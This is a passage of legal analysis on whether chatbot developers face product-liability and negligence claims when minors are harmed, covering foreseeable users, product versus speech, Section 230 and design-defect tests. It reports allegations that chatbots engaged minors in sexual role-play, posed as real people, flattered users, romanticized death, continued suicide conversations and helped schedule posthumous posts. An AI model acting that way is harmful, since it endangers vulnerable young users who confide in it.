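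Trial judges have continued to apply the intended-user rule even though the precedent behind it has been overruled. The law firm Marshall Dennehey notes that *Tincher* took no position on earlier decisions and invited lawyers to challenge them. CLM's *Pennsylvania Product Liability Resources*, a guide for practitioners, suggests that courts may revisit the rule because its rationale no longer stands. In *Muniz v. Stober*, Schmehl (2023) nevertheless followed *Phillips* when a factory worker sued over a plastic-cutting machine that had nearly severed his hand. The judge refused to consider users who were merely foreseeable, but he also refused to rule that the worker, whose job was to cut plastic, was not an intended user of the machine.

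In a more recent appeal, *L.T. v. Kubota Manufacturing of America Corporation*, Bowes (2025) sent to trial the negligence and strict liability claims of a boy who lost part of his leg under a reversing mower when he was seven. The boy was a bystander and his grandmother was driving, so the case does not settle the matter either. A family suing a chatbot company in Pennsylvania would be wise to plead both theories and to expect the company to cite *Phillips* against the strict liability claim.

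### The argument for designing with children in mind

The families in the lighter cases argued in much the same way that children will get hold of the product, that the maker knows they will, that the maker can reduce the danger, and that the maker must therefore design with children in mind. Each step is open to objections, some of which are stronger for chatbots than for lighters.

One objection to the first step is that children can get hold of almost anything. Hecht observed that children can hurt themselves with hammers, ladders and cars, and that makers need not childproof a product just because some children will certainly be hurt by it. He therefore considered how often children get hold of a product, and the evidence before him suggested that they got hold of only a small share of the lighters sold.

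Chatbot use is common among teenagers. In a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, 64 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they used chatbots, and about three in ten said they did so daily. ChatGPT was the most popular, at 59 per cent, while 9 per cent used Character.AI. In spring 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media, asked the same age group about AI companions and found that 72 per cent had tried one and about half used one regularly. Those figures probably include many teenagers who treat a general-purpose assistant as a companion, since so few in the Pew survey used Character.AI. Neither survey covered children under 13.

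The second step is that the maker knows children use its product. BIC conceded foreseeability for the purposes of its motion, so the Griggs family did not have to prove it at that stage. An AI company has no reason to concede the point, but it would struggle to deny that minors use its product. OpenAI's terms have allowed users from the age of 13, with a parent's permission for those under 18. In 2025, OpenAI added a study mode for students to ChatGPT, and Google began offering its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 through parent-managed accounts. Character.AI's 12-and-over rating showed that it was openly available to young teenagers.

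Chatbot companies can also learn more about their users than BIC could, because they hold conversations in which a user may mention a teacher or a tenth-grade exam. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was building a system to estimate from people's use of ChatGPT whether they were under 18. A company that knows it has many young users doesn't escape the duty because it can't tell which ones they are, since BIC had never heard of Kenneth Hempstead. Not knowing is a stronger argument when a jury decides whether the company acted carelessly in a particular conversation.

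A company can foresee that children will use a product without foreseeing that it will harm them. In *Metzgar v. Playskool Inc* (Mansmann, 1994), a 15-month-old boy had choked to death on a toy block. The trial judge thought the risk too small to be unreasonable, based on a figure of one death per 720,000 children from choking on small toys. On appeal, Judge Mansmann disagreed, because 11 such deaths in one year were enough for a "realistic threshold of risk". Judge Scirica objected that this approach would let anyone bring a design claim over a marble. The families in the lighter cases also had national estimates of deaths and injuries. The complaints against chatbot companies describe individual tragedies, which are a much weaker basis for estimating how often chatbots cause harm.

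The third step, that the maker can reduce the danger, was easy to meet in the cigarette-lighter cases because the companies did not contest feasibility at that stage. The main objection is that adults lose useful products. Hecht's examples were a nail gun for experienced carpenters and a sailboat built for speed. Making such products safe for the least capable user, he wrote, "would hold other users hostage to the lowest common denominator". At the oral argument, according to a transcript from Texas Courts, Justice Enoch imagined an elderly person who buys a pill bottle without a child-proof cap because such caps are hard to open, and whose grandchild then takes a pill. He asked why the manufacturer should face liability.

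Tokai argued that some adults with weak or stiff hands could not work a child-resistant lighter. Hernandez disputed this, and the objection soon lost most of its practical importance for lighters because federal regulators had already banned the manufacture and import of disposable lighters without child resistance after July 12, 1994. The objection is more serious for a chatbot, because limits on conversation can burden adults more than a stiff catch on a lighter does. Its strength depends partly on how accurate age assurance is, since most adults would lose little if the developer could apply the limits mainly to minors.

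A maker that can reduce the remaining risk must do so only if that risk is unreasonable. Caldwell thought the risk was reasonable because parents could prevent the harm, and he quoted a court that put the probability of harm at "virtually nil" when adults supervise properly. That reasoning assumes that parents can recognize the danger. Kenneth's mother had read BIC's warnings to keep its lighters away from children. A parent who sees a teenager doing homework with ChatGPT has no comparable warning that the conversation may turn to suicide.

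The most important difference between lighters and chatbots is probably that a lighter's danger is obvious. Many of the decisions in favour of lighter companies relied on this, so they help chatbot companies less than their number suggests. The difference may shrink as the lawsuits over chatbots become better known, which would make it harder for parents to say they had no idea of the danger and for developers to say they could not have foreseen the harm.

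The risk-utility test answers Caldwell's other concern, that every toolmaker would become an insurer. Hecht declined to exempt "simple tools" as a class because the test already protects them. A hammer is not defective for lacking a childproof feature, since its risks do not outweigh its usefulness. A court can therefore accept that children are foreseeable users of a product and still decide that its design is reasonable.

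### Age limits in the terms of use

A company whose terms say "adults only" or "13 and over" can argue that a younger child was not an intended user. This argument has worked at least once, in a case about a six-year-old injured using a Razor motorbike whose manual and warning excluded children under 12. A federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled that the child was not an intended user and rejected the strict liability claim, according to Tort Talk's *Summary Judgment Granted in Products Case Based Upon Intended User Analysis* (2018). The judge noted that foreseeable but unintended users might still have a negligence claim.

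The toy-block case shows the limits of such a label. The box was marked for ages one and a half to five, and the boy was 15 months old. Mansmann still revived the family's strict liability claim. She asked how a consumer could reasonably have understood the maker's intent, and thought that parents might take the label as a guide to a child's stage of development. Nothing on the box warned of choking, and the evidence did not show that the block was much more dangerous at 15 months than at 18.

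A "13 and over" term helps the families of most of the children in the chatbot suits. Under OpenAI's age limit, Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey were among its intended users, although the company might dispute whether their parents had given permission. The case of the Texas girl who allegedly began using Character.AI at nine is closer to that of the child on the motorbike.

A 12-year-old who uses a "13 and over" chatbot is closer to the boy with the block. The age limit matches the federal law on collecting children's data online, which protects children under 13. A parent who knows this may reasonably read the limit as a privacy rule rather than a warning that the chatbot is dangerous for a 12-year-old.

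An "adults only" term is clearer, but the company's other actions have to be consistent with it. If the company advertises to high-school students or accepts a 12-and-over rating in an app store, a reasonable consumer would doubt that the company is serious about the restriction.

Neither kind of term makes a child's use unforeseeable. Companies usually prohibit what they expect people to try, so an age limit can be evidence that the company expected younger users. BIC's packaging told buyers to keep its lighters away from children, and neither Rosenn nor Horton treated that warning as a reason to end the case. A child's breach of the terms may still support a defence of misuse or shared fault later in the case.

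### Four harder cases

If a school district licenses an assistant and gives each pupil an account, the pupils are intended users under either approach, whatever age limit applies to the public version. The developer's better argument is that it supplied a tutor, and a pupil who confides in it at midnight is using it for something else. Pennsylvania requires an intended use as well as an intended user. But Schmehl defined the use of the plastic-cutting machine broadly and treated most of the manufacturer's complaints about how the workers ran it as a question of misuse. On that reasoning, a pupil who confides in a chatbot is still using it for conversation. For negligence, the existing suits have made it easier to foresee that schoolwork can lead to personal conversations.

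A role-play app sold only to adults is more like a lighter. If its marketing is also aimed only at adults, a 15-year-old's strict liability claim would probably fail under *Phillips*. The negligence claim could survive, because so many teenagers use companion apps that the company should expect some to get access. In Texas, a jury would have to count the sexual or violent content as part of the app's value to adults. The family would therefore have a stronger argument against the company's weak age checks than against the content, since a stronger check would take less away from adult customers.

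The developer's position is strongest when a child uses a programming tool. Many AI companies sell access to a model through an application programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. A 15-year-old might write a simple chat program with it and begin confiding in the model. In *Phillips*, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania relied on an earlier case in which the maker of an electrical capacitor meant for qualified electricians did not have to warn about a danger that electricians already understood. A developer could make the same argument about a tool for professional programmers, unless it also promoted the tool to school coding clubs. If few children use the tool this way, even a New Hampshire judge might find the risk negligible. The argument is weaker if the child is using a finished app that another company built on the interface, because the child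 may be one of that app's ordinary customers.

A child who uses a parent's account is in much the same position as Kenneth with his stepfather's lighter. The account has an adult's birth date and payment details, but a developer can foresee that families share devices and passwords. Whether the child is an intended user should depend on the product, not on whose name is on the account. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania noted that an adult who borrows a lighter can be an intended user without having bought it. By the same logic, a 14-year-old using a parent's ChatGPT account could be an intended user, but would not be one on an adult-only app.

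Such a family would find it harder to prove carelessness. If the child had written about teachers and homework for months, a jury might decide the developer should have noticed that the user was a child. If the child had asked only one question, and any adult might have asked it, the developer might have had no reasonable way to know. The negligence claim would then probably fail, even though the child was a foreseeable user.

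## Whether chatbot output is a product or protected speech

A family that shows its child was a foreseeable user must still show that product liability law covers chatbots. Strict liability applies only to products, so those claims fail before a jury considers the design if a chatbot is a service, as OpenAI says ChatGPT is, or if the harm came from words alone. The companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies. If it does, a court may be unable to award damages for those replies under any theory, including negligence.

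The "product" label matters more in some states than in others. Where courts follow section 2 of the Third Restatement, a design claim requires nearly the same proof as negligence, so a family loses fairly little if the judge calls the chatbot a service. A family loses more in Florida and California, where a strict liability claim can succeed even if the developer was careful.

### Why courts do not treat ideas as products

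Section 402A of the Second Restatement does not define "product" but gives examples, including a car, a water heater and a chair. Section 19 of the Third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". It also includes other things, such as electricity, when their distribution and use are sufficiently similar to those of tangible property. A chatbot is intangible, so a family suing the developer has to argue that it is more like electricity than like a book's contents.

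Courts have generally refused to call ideas products, and two of the leading cases involved teenagers. In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), a mother blamed her son's suicide on the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, and a federal appeals court declined to extend strict liability to "words or pictures". After a 14-year-old shot and killed three students at a Kentucky high school, their parents sued companies behind video games, a film and websites he had used. In that case, *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the same court reasoned that a container such as a cassette could be a product, but the ideas it carries could not.

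The distinction between a product and the expression it carries makes sense for older media. A game console that overheats can burn anyone who touches it, whatever game is running. A story affects people only through how they interpret it, and one that disturbs a single reader may be harmless to thousands of others. If publishers were liable for such reactions even when they had not been careless, they would have a strong reason to publish only bland work.

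*Watters* closely resembles Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies, in which a teenage boy also died after long involvement in a fantasy role-play. But the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons sold everyone the same rulebooks, while Character.AI generated new text in response to what Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, typed. The company could have built the chatbot to respond differently when he mentioned suicide.

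### How Judge Conway drew the line in *Garcia*

Florida's supreme court had never decided whether an app is a product. When asked to extend strict liability, it considers the rule's purpose and what other courts have done. It had already extended the rule to injured bystanders and to companies that lease out products. In the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway followed the supreme court's method.

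In 2023, two judges in California took different approaches to whether social media is a product. A state judge held that Facebook is more like a service because it connects its users, but did not consider whether its recommendation algorithm might be a product. Later that year, according to National Law Review, a federal judge in the litigation over teenagers' social media use declined to treat whole platforms as products and instead asked whether each disputed feature was one. A feature qualified if it was comparable to tangible property, but not if it was closer to ideas and free expression. Under this approach, a service can contain several products.

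Conway also relied on *Brookes v. Lyft*, a 2022 decision by a Florida trial court. A Lyft driver had struck the plaintiff, who alleged that the company's app had distracted the driver. The judge held that the app was a product for the purpose of this claim, because the claim arose from a defect in the app and not from any idea expressed in it. Conway cited a similar recommendation in a case against the dating app Grindr, where the plaintiff objected to the lack of age detection and to a display that put the nearest users first.

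Garcia objected to the content of the chats, which included sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also objected to the app's design, because the characters had human mannerisms and the app lacked age checks, a reporting tool and a filter. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

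Ulmer and colleagues read the order as confirming that courts are extending a design-centred analysis from social media to AI. The order is a useful precedent for families, but the authority supporting it is weak. *Brookes* is a trial court's decision, and the parties ended the Grindr case before any judge adopted the recommendation. *Brookes* was also an easier case, because when an app distracts a driver, it hardly matters what the words on the screen mean. Sewell's mother alleged that the meaning of the words was part of what harmed him.

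### Sorting six alleged defects

The table applies Conway's distinction to six defects that families have alleged. She at least touched on all of them except flattery, although she mentioned suicide only in connection with what the characters wrote. In difficult cases, one test is whether the company could fix the problem without deciding which ideas the chatbot may express.

| Alleged defect | Likely side of the line | What could change the answer |
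|---|---|---|
| No age check | Design | Constitutional limits on compulsory age checks |
| No reporting tool | Design | Very little, since a report button changes no reply |
| Human mannerisms | Design, according to Conway | Some mannerisms are themselves text |
| Sexual replies | Content | The lack of an optional filter is a design claim |
| Flattery | Unsettled | Whether the claim is about training or about particular replies |
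| Continuing a conversation about suicide | Unsettled | Whether the claim is about failing to step in or about what the chatbot wrote |

Whether a chatbot's human mannerisms are product features or speech is less clear than Conway's treatment suggests. Character.AI displayed moving dots, as if a person were typing, and those are part of the interface. But it also produced stuttering and sounds such as "Uhm" as text. A novelist who writes a stutter into dialogue is making an artistic choice, and the company could say the same of its characters' stutters. Garcia's better argument was that these features made a machine seem like a person to a 14-year-old, whatever the character was talking about.

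Flattery is also hard to classify as design or content. A claim that GPT-4o tended to agree with users on any subject is about how OpenAI trained the model, and OpenAI could reduce that tendency without banning any topic or opinion. But if a family complains that one warm reply encouraged a dangerous idea, the complaint is about what the reply said.

The Habib family's complaint over the death of 15-year-old Mathias shows how a single conversation can involve both speech and product design. The family alleges that ChatGPT romanticized the deaths of ancient philosophers, which concerns ideas, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, which concerns a missing safeguard. According to Focal News, the family also alleges that Mathias asked for help scheduling social media posts to appear after his death, and that ChatGPT complied. That is closer to performing a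 task than to expressing an idea, so it would be hard to defend as protected speech.

A safeguard for such conversations has to process what the user writes, so unlike a report button, it is not neutral about subject matter. Still, a developer can be required to interrupt the exchange and put the child in touch with a person without taking a position on Stoicism. The families' claims are stronger when they seek a safeguard like this than when they ask a jury to disapprove of particular sentences.

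### Does the line collapse?

The law professor Goldman calls the distinction between design and content "completely nonsensical". He argues that an app's design is part of its developer's expression and deserves the same protection as its text. He also thinks nobody can describe a defect in the app without describing what the app does, and a chatbot produces words. He would have held that intangible things are never products.

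Conway said that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the chatbot's design, but that is true of everything a chatbot produces. By that reasoning, every claim about a chatbot's output would be a claim about design, and none would be about content. A month before her ruling, a federal judge in Illinois had rejected a similar argument in *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, a case about whether the gaming platform Roblox had addicted its users. The plaintiffs said that the companies could have fixed the addictive features without changing any content. The judge compared this to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers, on the theory that moving a chapter heading doesn't change the book's content.

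The best reply is that some features have nothing to do with what a chatbot expresses. A cliffhanger depends on the story, but an age check, a report button or a parental control works the same way whatever character the chatbot plays, and adults can still get every sentence. Some features are hard to classify, but judges often apply distinctions that have unclear cases, and they can decide feature by feature.

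A second reply is that no employee of Character Technologies wrote or approved the messages Sewell received, whereas an author chooses each sentence of a novel. A lawsuit over a novel therefore challenges the author's choice of words, while a design claim examines the company's choices about training, settings and safeguards. Goldman would answer that those choices are expressive too. That may be true of a decision to make a character sarcastic, but it is much harder to say what idea a company expresses by leaving out a way to report abuse.

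On remedies, Goldman wrote in May 2025 that, "until we hear otherwise", the First Amendment categorically prohibits the government from requiring age authentication online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking it. But in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided on June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority held that the burden on adults was incidental and that the law served an important interest without going much further than necessary.

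Goldman's categorical statement is therefore no longer correct, although the decision covers only part of what he was discussing. Texas was protecting children from sexual material that states may lawfully keep from them. The ruling supports a family's claim that a companion app should have checked ages before allowing sexual role-play. It gives much less support to a claim that a homework assistant should have checked every user's age before discussing philosophy, because minors have a right to read about philosophy. A family can also propose safeguards that don't require identifying anyone, such as protective defaults for all users.

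### What is left if a chatbot is a service

The families could still sue for negligence if a judge accepted OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a service, because a company can be careless in providing one. People routinely sue hospitals and bus companies without claiming that surgery or a bus ride is a product.

Plaintiffs would have to establish a duty of care, and Florida law normally imposes no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless the defendant has taken custody or control of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that the companies never had physical custody of Sewell but argued that Character Technologies' control over its app was enough. Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for this.

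Conway, of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, found a duty on another ground. Florida's supreme court held in *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992) that a duty arises when an activity "creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". An intermediate state appeals court held in *Aguila v. Hilton, Inc.* (2004) that the defendant must also be in a position to control the risk. Garcia had alleged in detail that the defendants knew of the dangers. Conway held that they had created such a risk by releasing the app to the public and were in a position to control it. This reasoning would apply equally to a service.

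Two other claims in Garcia's suit did not depend on whether the output was called a product or speech either. One relied on a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity live online when the person responsible should know that a child under 16 is watching. Conway let it proceed because neither side had properly argued whether a text conversation counts as simulation. In the other, Garcia alleged that the company had deceived users with characters that insisted they were real people. Goldman replies that such statements are part of the entertainment, not marketing.

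In lawsuits against OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman or helped him plan. OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence would be weaker against a family whose child had told the chatbot about wanting to die, because the company's system would have received the message.

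### The First Amendment defence

The First Amendment restrains the government, but it also applies to lawsuits between private parties, because a court that awards damages for speech is using the power of the state. The defendants in *Garcia* argued that the First Amendment barred all of the plaintiff's claims. They relied on the right of Character.AI's users to receive what the app produces, rather than on a right of their own to publish.

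A company usually cannot assert somebody else's rights. Conway made an exception, as the Supreme Court had done for a vendor who challenged a law on behalf of the young men it barred from buying beer. Goldman thinks the defendants used this strategy to avoid calling themselves the publisher, so that they could still deny being one if somebody sued them for defamation. But he believes they gave up some of their strongest arguments by doing so. He was also uneasy about celebrating a listener's rights when the listener had allegedly become addicted to the speech and used it to harm himself.

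The defendants still had to show that the output was speech. They compared it to video games and to social media, both of which the Supreme Court has protected. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court held that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. Conway objected that the defendants had asserted a resemblance without explaining it, and had not shown "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

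Conway found more help in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's solo opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. Barrett thought that an algorithm built to remove posts supporting a particular position carries out a person's choice. She was less sure about an AI tool that a company tells only to remove "hateful" posts, because the tool determines what is hateful and perhaps no person has made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second case and declined to hold that it was speech "at this stage", but she did not hold that it was unprotected. The defendants could have raised the defence again after discovery, but the parties settled.

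Conway's critics objected most strongly to this part of the order. FIRE (2025), the free-speech group, filed a brief supporting Character Technologies' request for an immediate appeal. It argued that chatbot output expresses the choices of developers, who select the training material and adjust the model until it produces what they want, and of users, who guide it with their messages. FIRE also pointed out that Barrett had said only that the constitutional analysis "might" be different for such tools.

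*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out that Barrett was asking whether a platform makes editorial choices, whereas the right at issue in *Garcia* belonged to the users. A reader's interest in a text does not obviously depend on how much thought went into producing it.

Three youth organizations argued the opposite before the ruling, in a brief by a law clinic at the University of Colorado. According to Grigic's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, they said that a language model generates text by statistical methods, without intent or expressive purpose. They noted that copyright law does not protect work without a human author and said that the First Amendment should not either. They also argued that the judge needed evidence before deciding.

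The copyright comparison is weak because copyright rewards authors, while the First Amendment also protects readers and can bar the government from suppressing a text that nobody owns. The clinic's best argument was the request for evidence, because how far a developer decides what its chatbot will express is a factual question that the developer's training records would help answer.

The critics probably have the better case on the narrow question of whether chatbot output is speech. FIRE observed that people have sued AI companies for defamation, which requires a false statement of fact. If chatbot output were not speech, nobody could bring these claims. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in one such case on May 19, 2025, two days before Conway's order. FIRE also warned that if the output were not speech, the government could order chatbots to leave the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American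 pilots of the Second World War, out of a student's history project. A judge has good reason to avoid a theory that would permit such an order.

However, FIRE's argument creates a problem for developers, because the more firmly a company insists that its training decisions shape every reply, the harder it is to describe a harmful reply as an accident that nobody could control. Garcia faced a similar problem. Her complaint described the characters' replies as the defendants' words, and FIRE quoted that passage as an admission that the developers' own choices shaped the output.

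Classifying the output as speech would not automatically end a case. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that constitutional protection would likely defeat most tort claims, including negligence, unless the plaintiff could meet the demanding test for unlawful incitement. Two older decisions support this argument. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), a federal court in Florida refused to impose a duty on television networks after a boy allegedly addicted to violent programmes committed violence himself. In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), a California appeals court warned that broadcasters would become much more cautious if they owed a duty of care for what they showed. OpenAI can cite that decision in the coordinated cases in San Francisco.

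Neither broadcaster could see who was watching or change a programme for one disturbed child, whereas a chatbot answers one person, who may have just disclosed a suicide plan. A court could accept that ChatGPT's output is speech and still hold that OpenAI had to act on such a disclosure, because the duty would arise from the information its system had received, not from disapproval of an idea.

The protection also varies with the subject. In *Brown* the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, so children have speech rights of their own. But states have long been able to keep minors from seeing sexual material that adults may lawfully see, and *Paxton* builds on that rule. Sexual replies to a 14-year-old may therefore be among the easiest to regulate, even though they fall on the content side of Conway's line. Discussions of death, suffering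 and philosophy would receive much stronger protection.

### Section 230

Internet companies facing lawsuits over harmful content usually rely on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court read the law as granting immunity for decisions to publish, withdraw or alter other people's material. FIRE notes that hundreds of courts have followed that reading.

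Section 230's immunity for content provided by others fits generated text badly. Users write the threats they post on a social network, but the sentences in a ChatGPT answer come from OpenAI's system and usually did not exist before. The statute also withholds immunity from anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information, and a company that trained the model and runs the app would have difficulty denying that it was responsible. A chatbot that only quoted another website would have a better claim to immunity.

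Character.AI's user-written characters come closest to the traditional case. The user supplies a character's name, description and definition, and might design it to be abusive. But according to Garcia's complaint, these characters rely mainly on the company's own programming and training data. The company could seek immunity for the user's description, but the model writes most of what a child reads.

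Section 230 is not among the defences that Conway set out in *Garcia*. According to news reports, OpenAI included it among the defences in its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, but that does not mean a judge has accepted it. The defence would also be hard to reconcile with a claim that ChatGPT's output is OpenAI's own protected expression, because Section 230 requires the company to say that the words came from somebody else. A defence based on users' right to receive speech avoids that contradiction because it leaves open who the speaker is.

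### The courts that may decide next

*Garcia* has settled, but the same arguments now appear in suits against OpenAI. Judge Ethan Schulman has 33 coordinated cases in San Francisco in which the product question is central. The families describe the defect as a set of deliberate decisions to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, which closely follows Conway's distinction.

In April 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss a related suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself, or to put it on hold while the state cases proceed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling dealt with the overlap between the two courts, not with whether chatbot output is a product or speech. A federal judge could now reach that question before Schulman does, though Schulman would not have to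 follow the answer.

The Florida State University litigation raises both issues in Florida, where Conway sits. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow whose husband died in the attack has replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct.

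If OpenAI wins there because the court finds that ChatGPT is not a product, the ruling would directly contradict Conway's approach and help the company against parents elsewhere. A win based on the factual nature of ChatGPT's answers or on the gunman's own crime would help it much less, because the parents in the suicide cases mostly complain about a relationship that ChatGPT built with their child over months, and no third person committed a crime in those cases.

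## How courts decide that a design is defective

A family that persuades a judge to treat a chatbot as a product must then prove that its design is defective. American courts mainly use the two tests that divided the lighter cases. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, which California calls the risk-benefit test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors can apply the first test from their own experience, while the second usually requires experts and company documents. Lighters tend to pass the consumer-expectations test because everybody knows what they do. Chatbots may do worse on it, but a judge may not let the jury use it.

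### California's two tests

The coordinated ChatGPT cases are in California, where *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* lets a plaintiff rely on either test. In 1970, Ray Barker was standing in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a machine like a large forklift, on a sloping building site. The load seemed to tip, his co-workers shouted at him to jump, and a falling piece of lumber hit him as he scrambled away. He argued that the loader should have had stabilizing arms, a roll bar and a seat belt. The company's experts replied that a seat belt would have made it harder to escape in an emergency. The judge told the jury to decide whether the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and the jury found for the company.

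Tobriner reversed the judgment and described two ways to prove a design defect. A plaintiff can show that the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Or the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury may consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what the safer design's cost and drawbacks would have been.

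California shifts the burden of proof to the maker, so the maker loses if the evidence about a safer design is evenly balanced. The family would lose in Texas or in a state that follows section 2 of the Third Restatement. Tobriner shifted the burden because the maker holds most of the technical knowledge. That is at least as true of OpenAI, since a family cannot examine its training records and internal test results before discovery. Tobriner also let the jury judge the design with hindsight, so on his reasoning a developer can be strictly liable for a danger it did not know of when it released the model.

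In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), the Supreme Court of California limited the consumer-expectations test. Terri Soule's Camaro had collided with another car. She said that a wheel had broken free and driven the floor into her ankles, while General Motors said that the force of the collision alone had broken them. The court held that jurors may use the test only if a product's users could conclude from everyday experience that it fell below minimum standards of safety. Drivers know that a car should not explode while idling at a stoplight, but they do not know how a wheel bracket should behave in an angled collision. The trial judge was therefore wrong to offer the jury this test, but Soule kept her $1.65 million because the mistake had probably not affected the verdict.

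This limit matters because, when the consumer-expectations test applies, the maker cannot bring in experts to argue that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. According to the notes to California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, the judge first decides whether the test applies, but in some cases may leave that decision to the jury.

The California Court of Appeal's decision in *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) shows the danger of relying on consumer expectations alone. In 2018 Mallory Harcourt left the key fob in her new Tesla Model X with the doors open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car into gear and drove it into her. At trial she gave up the risk-benefit test and argued only that ordinary consumers don't expect a two-year-old to be able to drive a car. The trial judge said she might be right about the defect but ended the case, and Justice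 Bromberg agreed on appeal. Most injuries surprise the people who suffer them, so if surprise were enough, every product would be defective. Bromberg also doubted that consumers share any minimum assumptions about how a car should guard against toddlers.

### A lighter under both tests

The Illinois Supreme Court applied both tests to a child's use of an adult product in *Calles v. Scripto-Tokai Corporation*. In March 1998 three-year-old Jenna Calles used an Aim N Flame, a utility lighter with a trigger and an on/off switch, to start a fire that killed her twin sister, Jillian. Their mother, Susan Calles, argued that the court should consider what a child would expect of the lighter. The court held that the ordinary consumer of a lighter is an adult, because adults typically buy and use lighters. Adults expect a flame when they pull the trigger, and they also expect that a child who gets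 hold of the lighter may start a fire. The lighter therefore passed the consumer-expectations test, and no jury could find otherwise.

Scripto-Tokai argued that the case should end there. Some Illinois appeals courts had exempted simple products with obvious dangers from the risk-utility test, beginning with a case about a restaurant worker whose arm went into an open deep-fat fryer. The supreme court rejected the exemption because it would let a maker leave out a cheap safety device, knowing that the obvious danger protected it from liability. The obviousness of a danger is therefore one factor in the risk-utility test, and it defeats a claim only if it outweighs all the others. The rule matters especially for children, because a danger obvious to the buyer may not be obvious to the child.

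The court weighed the lighter's risks and benefits using a list of seven factors by John Wade, a law professor at Vanderbilt University. Neither side has to offer evidence on every factor, and a court may consider other factors.

| Wade's factor | Evidence in *Calles* | Whom it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Usefulness to the user and the public | The lighter was cheap, lasted longer than matches and went out if dropped | Scripto-Tokai |
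| 2. Likelihood and seriousness of injury | National figures on fires, deaths and injuries; 25 earlier suits over similar accidents | Calles |
| 3. A safer substitute | BIC introduced a child-resistant utility lighter in the month of the fire | Neither |
| 4. The maker's ability to remove the danger at reasonable cost | Estimates of $0.40 and $0.03 a lighter; doubts about feasibility | Neither |
| 5. The user's ability to avoid the danger by taking care | Calles said she kept the lighters on a top shelf, but admitted she could have left them on the counter | Neither |
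| 6. The user's awareness of the danger | Calles knew what a child might do with a lighter | Scripto-Tokai |
| 7. The maker's ability to spread the loss through prices or insurance | The court discussed no evidence | Neither |

The case continued because of the fourth factor. The federal safety regulator had estimated that child resistance would add about $0.40 to the cost of each lighter. An internal company memorandum from 1996, disclosed in another lawsuit, gave a figure of $0.03. An expert for Calles thought the cost would have been negligible if the company had designed the lighter that way from the start. But the company questioned whether the device was safe, because if the user had to reset it after each failed attempt to light it, gas might build up and flare when the lighter lit. The regulator had exempted utility lighters from its 1994 rule for cigarette lighters because of this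 risk.

Only one factor clearly favoured Calles and two favoured the company, but the court found that reasonable jurors could disagree about how much each factor mattered and whether a safer lighter was feasible. Scripto-Tokai therefore could not win without a trial. The 25 earlier suits were also relevant to negligence because they helped to show what the company knew.

### What consumers expect of a chatbot

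In a lawsuit over a lighter, the typical user and the typical buyer are the same adult. Most users of a free chatbot buy nothing, and some are children. The lack of a price should not matter much, because section 402A protects people who bought nothing from the seller. Adam Raine, who died at 16, had subscribed to the paid version of ChatGPT, according to his parents' original complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025). Age is a harder issue, because a court following the Illinois approach would probably treat the ordinary consumer of ChatGPT as an adult, though a companion app used mainly by teenagers might have a teenager as its ordinary consumer.

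The adult viewpoint that defeated Susan Calles could help the parents in a chatbot case. Adults know what a child can do with a lighter, but an adult who lets a teenager use ChatGPT for homework does not expect it to become the teenager's confidant and then give instructions for suicide. The Raines base their claim on what a reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to do with a minor in crisis, so they do not need the court to adopt Adam's own expectations. A teenager's viewpoint might hurt some families, because someone who has used a companion app for months may have come to expect flattery and intense attachment from its characters.

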